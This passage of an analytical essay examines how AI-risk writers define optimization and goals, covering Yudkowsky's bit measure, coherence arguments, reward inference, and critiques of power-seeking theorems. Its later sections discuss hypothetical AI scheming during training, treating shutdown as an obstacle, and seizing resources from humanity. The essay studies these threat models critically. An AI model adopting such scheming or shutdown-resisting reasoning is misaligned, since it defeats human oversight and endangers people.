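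Yudkowsky explained why he used the word "process" in the comments under his post *Optimization* (September 2008). A commenter had said that he might put together a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but would manage only a litter, or possibly a wooden bicycle, on a desert island. He asked how powerful an optimizer that made him. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of "optimization processes" rather than just "optimizer", and that the other was that he wanted to describe natural selection. What people can build depends on more than their own abilities, and a nuclear power plant, for example, requires an economy and a history of science as well as engineers.

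"Process" thus lets the speaker avoid saying where the optimizer begins and ends, but the difficulty remains. Another comment in the thread described two identical computers locked underground on the Moon, running the same software, only one of which has enough energy to get itself out. The two will have very different effects on the future. Should we count the energy as part of the process, and if so, how much of the rest of the universe? One participant answered that he would judge optimization by its results, but we would still have to decide which things to attribute the results to.

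In the post, Yudkowsky claimed that the notion of a powerful optimization process is both necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If an AI's outputs break into computers across the internet, build molecular machines and kill everyone, it makes no difference whether someone considers the AI mechanical and therefore not really intelligent. It also doesn't matter for this purpose whether the AI feels anything or is hostile to people.

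Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, also of the Institute, wanted to drop "intelligence" as well. Their *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) reported psychological research in which laypeople associate intelligence with being creative, self-confident and socially competent, and with not being dishonest or unreliable. Researchers can make similar associations. J. Storrs Hall, for example, had cited the negative correlation between criminality and IQ in humans as partial evidence that machines may turn out more moral than we are. Muehlhauser and Helm thought that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, and wrote "machine superoptimizer" where others would write "machine superintelligence". A superoptimizer need not be sentient, or understand anything in Searle's sense. If it maximizes paperclips, its skill gives us no reason to expect it to be honest, to stop at a modest number,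 or to listen to moral argument.

Replacing "mind" with "optimization process" removed consciousness and humanlike motives but kept goals. Muehlhauser and Helm defined a superoptimizer as very capable of achieving its goals, "whatever they are", in a wide variety of environments. Yudkowsky's 2008 posts used a *preference ordering* instead of a goal, meaning a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, and he allowed that it may be implicit. An optimization process, in his sense, is anything that brings about outcomes that rank high in some ordering and would be unlikely to arise by chance.

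### Optimization in bits

*Optimization* begins with the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a vehicle. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always leave the car without air conditioning. The Corolla isn't optimal, since a small share of the possible designs would be faster or safer, but it is optimized, because its designers had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that make a working car.

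Yudkowsky quantified this in bits. If *p* is the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high in the process's ordering as the outcome it achieved, its optimization power is log₂(1/*p*) bits. (Where outcomes can't be counted, calculating the share requires a *measure*, a rule that assigns a size to each region of possibilities.) A process that achieves an outcome in about the top millionth of its ordering exerts about 20 bits, since 2^20 = 1,048,576.

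A small example shows what the formula requires. Suppose a machine sets eight coins in a row, with the third showing tails and the other seven heads. The coins have 2^8 = 256 possible arrangements.

| Ordering | Arrangements that rank at least as high | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| The more heads, the better | 9 of 256 | about 4.8 bits |
| The more tails, the better | 255 of 256 | about 0.006 bits |
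| This exact arrangement is best, and the rest tie | 1 of 256 | 8 bits |
| All arrangements tie | 256 of 256 | 0 bits |

The coins lie in the same positions in every row, so the ordering is an input to the calculation. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008), Yudkowsky listed it as one of two things the calculation requires. The other is the measure, which matters just as much. If the coins were bent so that each would land heads 90% of the time if thrown, the chance of at least seven heads would be 0.9^8 + 8 × 0.9^7 × 0.1, or about 0.81, and the 4.8 bits in the top row would shrink to about 0.3.

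Readers soon questioned whether the number measures anything worth calling power. Shane Legg, who had written on how to define machine intelligence and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to hit if the whole space slopes towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically out of reach if the slopes lead elsewhere. Phil Goetz gave the example of searching for the shortest vector. If the vector has ten coordinates, each with a value from 0 to 1,023, the best point has every coordinate at zero and is one of 2^100 possibilities, so finding it takes 100 bits of optimization power. With a hundred coordinates it takes 1,000 bits, yet the same few lines of code solve both problems by lowering each coordinate until it reaches zero. Legg pointed out that Yudkowsky had offered the measure as a way of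 quantifying the power of a mind, and that nobody would call this program a powerful mind.

Yudkowsky answered that people confuse how hard a problem feels with how much optimization its solution involves. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their work once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, but the program still had to win each game. Kasparov, the champion it beat, should therefore be compared with Deep Blue and not with its programmers. Yudkowsky also distinguished optimization power from intelligence, which he took to be *efficient* optimization and would estimate by dividing optimization power by the resources used. On this view evolution is stupid, even though it can make a butterfly and engineers can't, because it uses millions of species and immense stretches of time.

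Another of his remarks to Legg matters more for the question of goals. He wrote that whether he would bother to call something an optimization process at all depends on whether it achieves the "same goal" across multiple occasions, conditions and starting points. If any small disturbance would have made it end up elsewhere, a single chain of cause and effect describes it well enough and "there is no point in describing the system as having a goal". One can't draw this distinction from the number in bits, since that can be calculated from a single outcome.

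A high number of bits is also not good evidence of an optimizer by itself. Yudkowsky had said that the measure is how surprising an event would be if there were no optimization processes around, and that it therefore "plugs directly into Bayesian updating". A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* thought this repeated a familiar mistake about p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. An observer needs to compare the probability of the actual outcome without an optimizer to its probability with one. If we know that any optimizer in the area would exert at least 100 bits, then an outcome worth only 10 bits is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter was right, because the bits become evidence only when combined with some expectation of what an optimizer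 would have achieved.

### When it pays to speak of preferences

If the ordering is an input, somebody has to supply it, and a careless observer can choose one that makes any outcome look like a success. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in the first comment under *Optimization* that unless we start with a narrow enough idea of what preferences are possible, we might explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences. He found it interesting how little trouble this seems to cause in practice.

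Yudkowsky replied with a test that the post had already sketched and that, like Dennett's test for real patterns, was based on description length. Suppose you send someone a message about what a mind wants and how powerful it is. Treating the system as an optimization process has predictive benefit only if the message shortens your description of later events by more than its own length. In the reply, he said that beliefs about a system's preferences must allow predictions in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others.

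Yudkowsky also explained, in the second paragraph of his reply, why Hanson's problem is rare in practice. Most of the things we find it useful to call optimizers have preferences that stay stable for longer than the period over which we repeatedly observe them. He thought that suspecting such stability was enough of a starting point for dealing with aliens or evolution. With humans we have extra help, because members of the same class often want similar things.

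The eight coins show why stability matters. Suppose an observer sees the arrangement tails, heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails, heads, and says the machine wanted exactly this. Reporting the arrangement takes 8 bits, one per coin, and naming it as the target also takes 8 bits, so the observer has saved nothing, as with the twitching robot. Suppose the machine then runs ten times.

| What the observer sees | Direct report | Report that names targets | Saving |
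|---|---|---|---|
| One run, with the target named afterwards | 8 bits | 8 bits | 0 bits |
| Ten runs with the same arrangement | 80 bits | 8 bits | 72 bits |
| Ten runs with a new arrangement each time | 80 bits | 80 bits | 0 bits |

In the middle row, the observer names the target once and uses it ten times. In the last row, the observer has to name a new target for each run, which always takes at least as much description as it saves. Describing a system by its target is therefore useful only if the target persists across runs, at least when the observer infers the target from the behaviour alone.

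The table leaves out the bits needed to tell the recipient that there is a target. *Measuring Optimization Power* counts these too. Some of the evidence goes to establishing that there is an optimizer, some to working out its target, and some to estimating its power, and whatever prediction is left over is an "epistemic profit". If the claim that there is a target takes, say, 20 bits, the net saving after *n* identical runs is 8(*n* − 1) − 20 bits, which is −4 after three runs and 4 after four.

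What persists can be a rule rather than a particular arrangement. If the machine turned over the leftmost coin after every run and left the rest alone, no arrangement would appear twice in succession, but one short rule would cover them all. A commenter, Caledonian, complained that people consider only preferences like their own, and that anyone speculating about aliens or AIs ought to justify that restriction. The stability condition addresses part of this complaint, since it allows a machine to have a preference we would find bizarre, as long as the preference persists.

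But a rule that keeps turning over the same coin doesn't sound much like wanting, and Yudkowsky saw that saving bits wasn't enough to make something an optimizer. If a coin always comes up heads, he wrote, there is no need to say that it always *wants* to come up heads, because we can just say that it always does. Eight coins glued to a board would save the observer 72 bits over ten runs, as many as a machine that set them the same way each time. He therefore added a second condition, that there should be no better description that avoids talk of optimization.

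He expected preferences to win this competition when we can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Deep Blue clearly meets this condition. If its opponent makes an odd move that takes the game somewhere no one has analysed, nobody can say which moves will follow, but Deep Blue will probably still win. Billiard balls don't meet it, because normally nobody can predict where they will come to rest without following the collisions. The glued coins don't meet it either, because they have no intermediate steps to lose track of. The condition is close to the definition that Flint later gave in *The ground of optimization*, though Flint's definition does not depend on what anyone can predict.

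Yudkowsky's 2008 criterion for an optimizer depends partly on what the observer knows. He described it as a guide to "when to take the intentional stance", which is Dennett's term. He called its condition about better descriptions "an epistemic criterion more than a physical one", because a sufficiently powerful mind, like Dennett's Martians, might not need to take the intentional stance towards a human being. Dennett thought the Martians would be missing something, and his test for a real pattern doesn't depend on what anyone knows, so on this point Yudkowsky's account is more observer-relative than Dennett's.

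That is less of a problem for a writer on AI risk than it may sound. A physicist who could follow every transistor in a deadly machine wouldn't need to call it an optimization process, but the machine would be just as dangerous. The observer's knowledge affects how best to predict the outcome. The description therefore depends partly on the observer, so "this machine has a preference ordering" can't serve as a purely physical premise in an argument about what the machine will do.

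A later formalization applied compression to the state of the world rather than to the observer's message. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) credits both Yudkowsky and Flint with the idea of optimization as compression, and says that to optimize a system is to reduce the number of bits needed to represent its state under a particular encoding. Seven heads and a tail take few bits in a code that gives short descriptions to arrangements with many heads, and more in a code that favours tails. The code, which somebody or something still has to choose, takes the place of the ordering in Yudkowsky's formula.

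### Cycles and approximations

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky said that one can't interpret a system as performing optimization while it cycles through the same states, unless those states are themselves worth a great deal to it. In evolution, for example, gene variant A can drive out B, B can drive out C, and C can drive out A. A population of B then gives way to A, A gives way to C, and C gives way to B again.

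His formula leads to the same conclusion. To score the arrival at A, we count the states that rank at least as high as A. C beats A and B beats C, so we count all three by following the chain. The share is 3 out of 3, or 0 bits, and the result is the same for every state the population reaches. Yet the cycle is completely predictable, and stating the rule once would compress a very long record of it. Like the coin that always lands heads, it shows that a process can be easy to describe without being an optimization process. In decision theory terms, the ordering has to be *coherent*, meaning free of cycles and contradictions, so that a single ranking or utility function can represent it.

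The exclusion worried a commenter, Lara Foster, who thought that people's preferences are often circular too. She suggested that a girl in middle school, asked to rank boys, might prefer Billy to Joey, Joey to Micky, and Micky to Billy. By Yudkowsky's standard, people with such preferences aren't optimizing anything. Foster also described a man living on the street who takes a tiring job for security, then finds security dull and misses the uncertainty.

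Other participants tried to show that the seemingly circular preferences were consistent. One pointed out that if a jailer offers you food, water or a good book every few hours, you would be foolish to pick the same thing each time. A single lasting preference for a day with some of each explains all the choices. The man who became secure was judging his options at different times and in different circumstances, and had perhaps been wrong about how security would feel.

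These replies are sensible, but each one removes a cycle by describing the options in more detail, so that "a book" becomes "a book after a meal". With enough detail, no choice can contradict an earlier one, which is the same problem we saw with the twitching robot. The extra detail is worth having only if it also lets us predict what the prisoner will take tomorrow.

Another participant answered Foster by quoting Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Singularity*, written three months earlier, in June 2008. Yudkowsky had conceded there that evolution and human beings both lack a consistent utility function, and that the label therefore fits them only approximately. He meant the term "optimization process" to convey the sort of work they do, without claiming that they do it perfectly.

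Writers on AI risk were open about coherence, though critics have since charged them with quietly assuming machines that have coherent, lasting targets. Yudkowsky said that his measure needs an ordering, that a process whose ordering contains cycles does not qualify, and that his two main examples fit the ideal only roughly. He had already written in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions". Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Muehlhauser and Helm assumed coherence rather than arguing for it, and said in a footnote that they had in mind a future AI whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs, not the reinforcement learners of their day. In the same chapter they observed that individual humans have incoherent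 preferences, and that a superoptimizer told to satisfy human desires might therefore do better by rewriting those desires.

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay also described a danger that did not involve a lasting target. At the start, he listed several ways of wiping out the human species that he thought easier than building a friendly AI. One was to design a self-modifying system, such as directed evolution, that does *not* keep an invariant optimization target. He listed keeping a target fixed while a system rewrites itself among the technical problems that the builders of a friendly AI would have to solve.

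Still, the assumption needs support even when it is stated openly, and the admission about approximation provides none. If the two best-known optimization processes lack consistent utility functions, we can't conclude that a machine will have one just because we call it an optimization process. That conclusion needs an argument like Omohundro's. Yudkowsky's posts on the measure also set no limit on how rough the approximation can be, so a reader can't tell whether the term still applies to a process that changes its target every year or has a few cycles among a thousand sensible preferences.

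A different assumption did slip in, with less notice. In LessWrong's 2012 rerun of *Optimization*, a commenter complained of an "unvoiced assumption that powerful optimizers are intelligent problem solvers". The commenter asked how the measure would compare the engineers who designed the Corolla with the oil refinery that made its fuel, as distinct from the people who planned the refinery. A refinery sorts an enormous number of molecules into products that random mixing would practically never separate, so its score in bits must be extremely high. Its ordering has no cycles and its target lasts as long as the plant does, but it does nothing to find more crude oil if the supply stops.

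Yudkowsky had an answer to this, but it was not part of his measure. He ended *Measuring Optimization Power* by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and he had already suggested to Legg that optimization isn't really interesting until it has to cross several domains or unknown ones. For that reason he put human intelligence and natural selection above beavers building a dam. A refinery works in one domain, which is a good reason not to fear it. But this also means that, contrary to his claim, the notion of a powerful optimization process is not sufficient for discussing an AI that could do harm on a global scale. The fear depends on the flexible choice of means that belongs to the strong sense of "goal-directed", and a system can score arbitrarily many bits without that flexibility.

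## The charge that coherent, lasting goals were assumed, 2017 to 2025

Yudkowsky's 2008 definition excluded processes with cyclic preferences, but it gave no reason to expect a capable machine to lack such preferences. He gave one in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), arguing that an agent with cyclic preferences will end up worse off by its own standards. He concluded that a machine clever enough to avoid this will look to us, at least roughly, as if it maximizes a utility function. Critics replied that the argument works only if we already assume that the machine cares about the right sort of outcomes.

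### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay $1 to trade a slice for one she likes better. She has a slice of mushroom, and a seller offers her three swaps.

| Swap | She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mushroom and $1 | Pineapple | $1 |
| 2 | Pineapple and $1 | Onion | $2 |
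| 3 | Onion and $1 | Mushroom | $3 |

She now has the slice she started with, is $3 poorer, and is ready to make the same trades again. Ten rounds would cost her $30. Philosophers call this a money pump. (The toppings are Yudkowsky's, but in his version only one swap costs anything, and a round costs a penny.) No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to give onion a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher one than mushroom, and mushroom a higher one than onion, so onion's number would have to be higher than itself.

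Yudkowsky calls her purchases a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better. She could have kept the first slice and the $3. Any of the six possible rankings of three toppings would protect her from this loss, so the argument doesn't determine which topping she should like best.

Gambles can produce the same kind of loss. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with a coin toss in front, which halves each chance of winning. Before the toss, someone with these preferences will pay a penny to switch from the $1 million gamble to the $5 million one. If the toss goes well, she will pay another penny to switch back.

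Yudkowsky set limits on what this sort of argument establishes. He imagined a hospital administrator called Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Unless we can view Robert as putting a consistent price on a life, he could have saved more lives with the same money. But if Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no options fall in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 equally well. He may never have thought of a number. Yudkowsky also said that his demonstrations were not proofs, and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He claimed that if an AI's inconsistencies are too subtle for us to notice, it may make sense for us to treat it as coherent.

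### How to escape the pump

The pizza buyer can defend herself. She can say that she enjoys swapping, and that a mushroom slice at the end of a tour is better than one that never left her hand. She has then held four different things, and the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 represent her preferences among them perfectly well, with the price of each swap already counted. Whether her purchases reveal a cycle depends on how we describe what she bought. If she began with $10:

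| What we count as an outcome | What her three purchases reveal |
|---|---|
| The topping alone | A cycle |
| The topping and the money she has left, assuming she always prefers more money | A cycle |
| The topping and the money she has left, with no such assumption | A consistent ranking |
| The whole history of slices and payments | A consistent ranking, whatever she buys |

In the second row, her purchases show that she prefers mushroom with $7 to onion with $8, onion with $8 to pineapple with $9, and pineapple with $9 to mushroom with $10. Her preferences become circular once we add the assumption about money, that she prefers mushroom with $10 to mushroom with $7. Yudkowsky acknowledged this assumption in a footnote and suggested that the penny could stand for wasted time instead, but someone who enjoys the tour doesn't think the time was wasted either.

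The argument has no force until someone decides which differences between outcomes count. We make that decision about pizza without noticing, because few people care about a slice's history. Making it for an unfamiliar machine means assuming something about what the machine cares about.

Shah made the general version of this point in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), using a utility function that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does. He accepted much of Yudkowsky's reasoning, including that a powerful agent could spot any of its mistakes that we could. We should therefore expect to find none that we could exploit, and may as well model the agent as maximizing expected utility. But Shah denied that this tells us anything about danger, because the problems people worry about belong to systems that are goal-directed or are explicit reward maximizers,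 and a machine could fit the mathematical model without being either.

Shah argued only against the claim that we can infer goals from intelligence alone. He treated the claim that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed machines as a separate argument, so someone could accept his conclusion and still worry a lot about AI.

One might try to block the escape by allowing only certain descriptions. Richard Ngo examined this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He pointed out that the standard axioms of utility theory concern an agent's preferences among hypothetical options at a single moment, whereas the prediction about AI concerns behaviour observed over time. To apply the axioms to that behaviour, we have to say what the outcomes are. They might be world-trajectories (complete histories of the universe) or world-states (snapshots of it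 at an instant).

Ngo's example was a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are trajectories, she likes round trips, but if they are states, she has spent $150 to end up where she could have stayed for free.

Ngo found several problems with defining preferences over states, even though doing so seems to give the argument content. No coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states instead of trajectories, or to keep the same utility function over time. (He accepted that a very capable machine would mostly preserve its utility function, because it would have so much to lose from a change.) Restricting ourselves to states also rules out natural goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No one could tell from a snapshot of the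 world whether the writer had succeeded, since records get lost or falsified.

Besides, the traveller never returns to the same state, because she is older and remembers the trip. Strictly speaking, then, no series of choices can reveal a cycle among states either. We normally ignore such differences, but no theorem rules out an agent that cares enormously about them. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to use Shah's "goal-directedness" instead, which is at least openly subjective. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the overall argument.

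The point about sunburn is weaker than it seems, because nobody predicts anything from complete states of the universe. If we can group all the occasions when the traveller is in San Francisco and correctly predict that she will pay to leave again, the rough description is a good one, and the cycle is a real feature of her behaviour. But we would believe this because of her record, and we could not have worked out in advance which description to use from any theorem about rational choice.

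### Pressure towards consistency

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objected that Shah had argued about logical implication, when risk depends on probability. An argument that rules out no behaviour can still show that some behaviours are much more likely than others. She also thought that a system with conflicting internal preferences has a reason to change if it can notice and correct the conflict, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits everything it has done.

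She gave the example of an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 a week by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. The program may have wanted this exact sequence of deals. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to have money, and has weighed the two differently at each step, it is failing by its own standards.

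Grace knew that people often define preferences by behaviour, so she tried to show that internal preferences could be something more than behaviour. In her example, two couples each sit in a parked car. One couple is happy there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but we expect the second to drive off eventually.

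She guessed that removing conflicts of this kind usually makes a system more goal-directed in Shah's sense. A creature that can't decide whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to value one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less once it has settled. A company that keeps rotating three chief executives with different plans spends a lot of effort undoing its own work.

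This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the redescription trick makes coherence irrelevant. But it applies only to a system that already has preferences about things like money and gym memberships, and whether advanced machines will have such preferences was a large part of the dispute. Grace said that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature without anything like preferences, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* includes the same limit. She also didn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent, and many still choose inconsistently between the million-dollar gambles.

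Pressure can also come from outside, through designers, selection or competition. If engineers train a delivery robot by scoring the parcels it delivers per hour, driving in circles will lower its score, so training will tend to remove the habit whether or not the robot preferred to drive that way. This is a solid reason to expect the robot not to drive in circles. But it depends on the engineers' decision to score deliveries, which doesn't follow from any coherence theorem, and it applies only to waste that affects the score.

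The pressure also doesn't have to continue until the system has a utility function. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) denied the premise that theorems show an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. An agent whose preferences have gaps might avoid loss without a utility function. Suppose Ana has no preference between a week in Rome and a new bicycle, and still has none when $50 is added to the Rome trip. She does prefer Rome with $50 to Rome without it. No single set of numbers can represent these preferences, because the bicycle would need the same number as both versions of the trip.

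A seller might try to exploit Ana by offering her the bicycle for her Rome trip and $50, and then the Rome trip alone for the bicycle. She can protect herself by refusing anything she likes less than an option she has already given up. She then never loses the $50, and she still has no utility function. A machine under pressure to stop wasting money could adopt the same rule without acquiring a utility function.

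Consistency doesn't guarantee a lasting goal either. Grace noted that a creature which values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days is not incoherent, and feels no obvious internal pressure to change. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* disputes that capable systems will have unchangeable final goals, or one fixed utility function over states. It suggests that the values of real intelligent systems influence their decisions differently in different contexts, which seems a fair description of people. It presents this discussion as low-confidence speculation, but the claim that capable systems will have fixed goals also needs evidence.

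### What behaviour leaves open about reward

Grace's answer relies on a system's actual preferences, so it would help to be able to infer them from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a given behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour.

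To see why, let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward a system can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on as usual. Its behaviour is optimal if, in every situation,

*Q*(*s*, the action it takes) ≥ *Q*(*s*, any other action).

If all rewards are zero, every *Q* is zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true whatever the system does. So the pizza buyer could be indifferent to everything, including money, and have no reason to refuse a swap.

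Unlike the function we invented for the twitching robot, the zero reward makes nothing better than anything else. To get more useful answers, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions under which departing from the observed behaviour would lose a lot of reward, and they favoured small rewards. These preferences usually exclude the zero reward, but they come from the analyst, not the behaviour.

All of this assumes that the system is good at getting what it wants. People often aren't, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treated behaviour as the joint product of a *reward*, which ranks outcomes, and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and may do so badly. Take a man who says he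 is on a diet and eats a biscuit every evening:

| How he chooses | What he values | Prediction for tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best option | Eating a biscuit | Biscuit |
| Always picks the worst option | Not eating a biscuit | Biscuit |
| Acts from habit, whatever he values | Nothing | Biscuit |
| Plans sensibly but gives in to temptation | Losing weight | Biscuit |

Most people would choose the last row, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations won't reliably lead to it. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program for it. A planner and a reward that reproduce some behaviour together form a program for that behaviour, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Explanations like those in the first three rows come within a fixed number of bits of this limit,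 because they need only the behaviour and a few extra instructions. The explanation in the last row can't be much shorter, and Armstrong and Mindermann argued that it will probably be longer, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are desire and which are weakness.

They assumed that the observer knows the man's complete *policy*, meaning what he would do in every situation, so watching him for longer would not solve the problem. Picking the option with the highest reward gives the same action as putting a minus sign in front of every reward and picking the option with the lowest. So even if we had found the right planner and reward, reversing both would give an explanation that predicts exactly the same behaviour and is only slightly longer.

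This hardly matters if we only want to predict behaviour. We expect the same moves from a chess program whether we say it wants to win and pursues that goal well, or wants to lose and pursues that goal as badly as possible. But if we gave each of these rewards to a new and better planner, one machine would try to win and the other to lose. People arguing about advanced AI often do something similar when they take the goal they ascribe to a current system and imagine a much more capable system pursuing it. Behaviour and simplicity alone are not enough to determine which goal to carry over. Armstrong and Mindermann thought that an observer also needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

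### Goals as things inside, and "wanting" as behaviour

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that some writers on AI risk were wrong to think of a goal as a distinct thing inside a system that drives its behaviour. They called this view "goal realism" and preferred to treat talk of goals as shorthand for patterns in behaviour.

The picture matters because of an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training only to gain power later. Far more goals could give a machine a reason to scheme than would make it sincerely helpful. If training fills the goal slot roughly at random from the goals that produce good behaviour, the machine will probably be a schemer. Belrose and Pope replied that the same kind of counting would imply that neural networks never learn anything useful. Far more functions fit the training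 examples and fail on new ones than fit both, yet trained networks often do well on new examples. They added that if there is no slot, training can't fill it at random, as the argument assumes.

Belrose and Pope also recalled an objection that Jerry Fodor, the realist about beliefs, had raised against natural selection. If every small dark moving thing in a frog's environment is a fly, selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small dark moving things. Fodor concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope thought it more sensible to give up the idea that the frog must have one precise inner aim.

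The reply to the counting argument is persuasive, because we can't infer much from the number of possible goals without knowing how likely training is to produce each one. The rejection of goal realism is less reassuring, because a pattern in behaviour can be dangerous too, and good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Someone who thinks the frog has no precise aim may still want to know how it will respond to a lead pellet.

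Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already made the case for worry in terms of behaviour. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), he said that a system wants something, in this sense, if it keeps returning to a target whatever obstacles it meets. He made no claim about what goes on inside the system or how it feels. He argued that long tasks in a complicated world are full of surprises, so a machine that can finish them must be good at getting round obstacles. He therefore thought that being able to do such tasks and tending to "want" things were more or less the same.

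Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) similarly describes intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards outcomes. It treats a machine as wanting something if it behaves as though it does. A chess program "wants" to win in that it guards its pieces and exploits its opponent's mistakes. The word "steering" openly presupposes a target, because steering means directing something towards a destination.

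If a machine can complete a month-long project despite many surprises, Soares's argument gives us good reason to call it goal-directed in the weak sense, at least for that month. The argument does not show that the machine has a target that outlasts the project. A building contractor may overcome strikes, floods and late deliveries to finish a house, then do the same for a client who wants something quite different. The contractor is also unlikely to treat planning laws as just another obstacle. A defender of Soares can answer that a machine good enough at removing obstacles may well treat an attempt to switch it off as one of them, and so could be dangerous before the project ends. That fear is reasonable, but it depends on which means the machine will consider, and we can't infer that from its success at long tasks.

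The book goes further and argues that trained machines will come to want strange things that nobody intended. In one of its comparisons, evolution gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, and humans then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies" instead of evidence. The complaint is strongest against this claim about what machines will want. We can work out that long tasks require a way round obstacles by thinking about the tasks, but to find out what a particular kind of training makes a machine want, we have to study machines trained that way.

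### From useful power to catastrophe

Even a machine with a consistent, lasting target might not try to take over the world. The usual argument for expecting it to try relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals are likely to seek power and resources because these help with so many goals. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, distinguished the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Catastrophe follows only from a still stronger claim, that the agent will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if it succeeded.

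Thorstad used himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people want some money and power, but very few want to rule the world.

Several researchers have tried to prove that artificial agents will tend to seek power, and Thorstad examined what their theorems assume. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares published one of the earliest of these theorems in 2015. Their model divides the universe into regions and gives a superintelligent agent preferences over the state of each region. The agent maximizes the sum of its utilities across all regions over a finite number of steps. They found that the agent loses no utility by draining resources from a region it is indifferent to, and will prefer to do so if it can gain more by using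 them elsewhere.

Suppose there are two regions, and people live in the second, which contains 10 units of resources. Each unit is worth 1 to the agent if moved to the first region. An agent that is indifferent to the second region moves all 10 units and gains 10. An agent that also loses 2 for each unit taken from the people would be worse off by 1 for every unit it moved, so it moves none. The theorem correctly describes an indifferent agent, but it doesn't show whether the machines people build will be indifferent. The model also assumes an agent that maximizes a utility function over states, so it can't help show that a machine will be such an agent.

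A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) assumes only that the agent receives rewards under some reward function. They proved that any desirable reward function can be transformed into many undesirable ones. Thorstad objected that designers don't pick reward functions blindly, so we need to know what will happen under the ones they are likely to choose. He also observed that the theorem is most directly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, neither of which amounts to disempowering humanity.

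Thorstad also complained that such models make their agents wise enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so. He noted that existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. Reproducing a judgement is different from caring about it, and Thorstad accepted that someone could argue that superintelligent machines won't be moved by moral reasons. He insisted only that the claim needs an argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he extended his criticism to the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concluded that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking.

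Thorstad's criticisms don't show that advanced machines will be safe, because a theorem that fails to establish a danger is not evidence that the danger is absent. They do help to identify what someone who argues from "this machine is an optimizer" to "this machine will try to take over" has to add:

| Premise | What the machine must be like | Something that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Its choices in different situations favour the same outcomes, under a description that we could use to predict them | The traveller who likes going round in circles |
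| Duration | Its target lasts at least as long as the harmful plan would take | A chess player who cares only about the current game |
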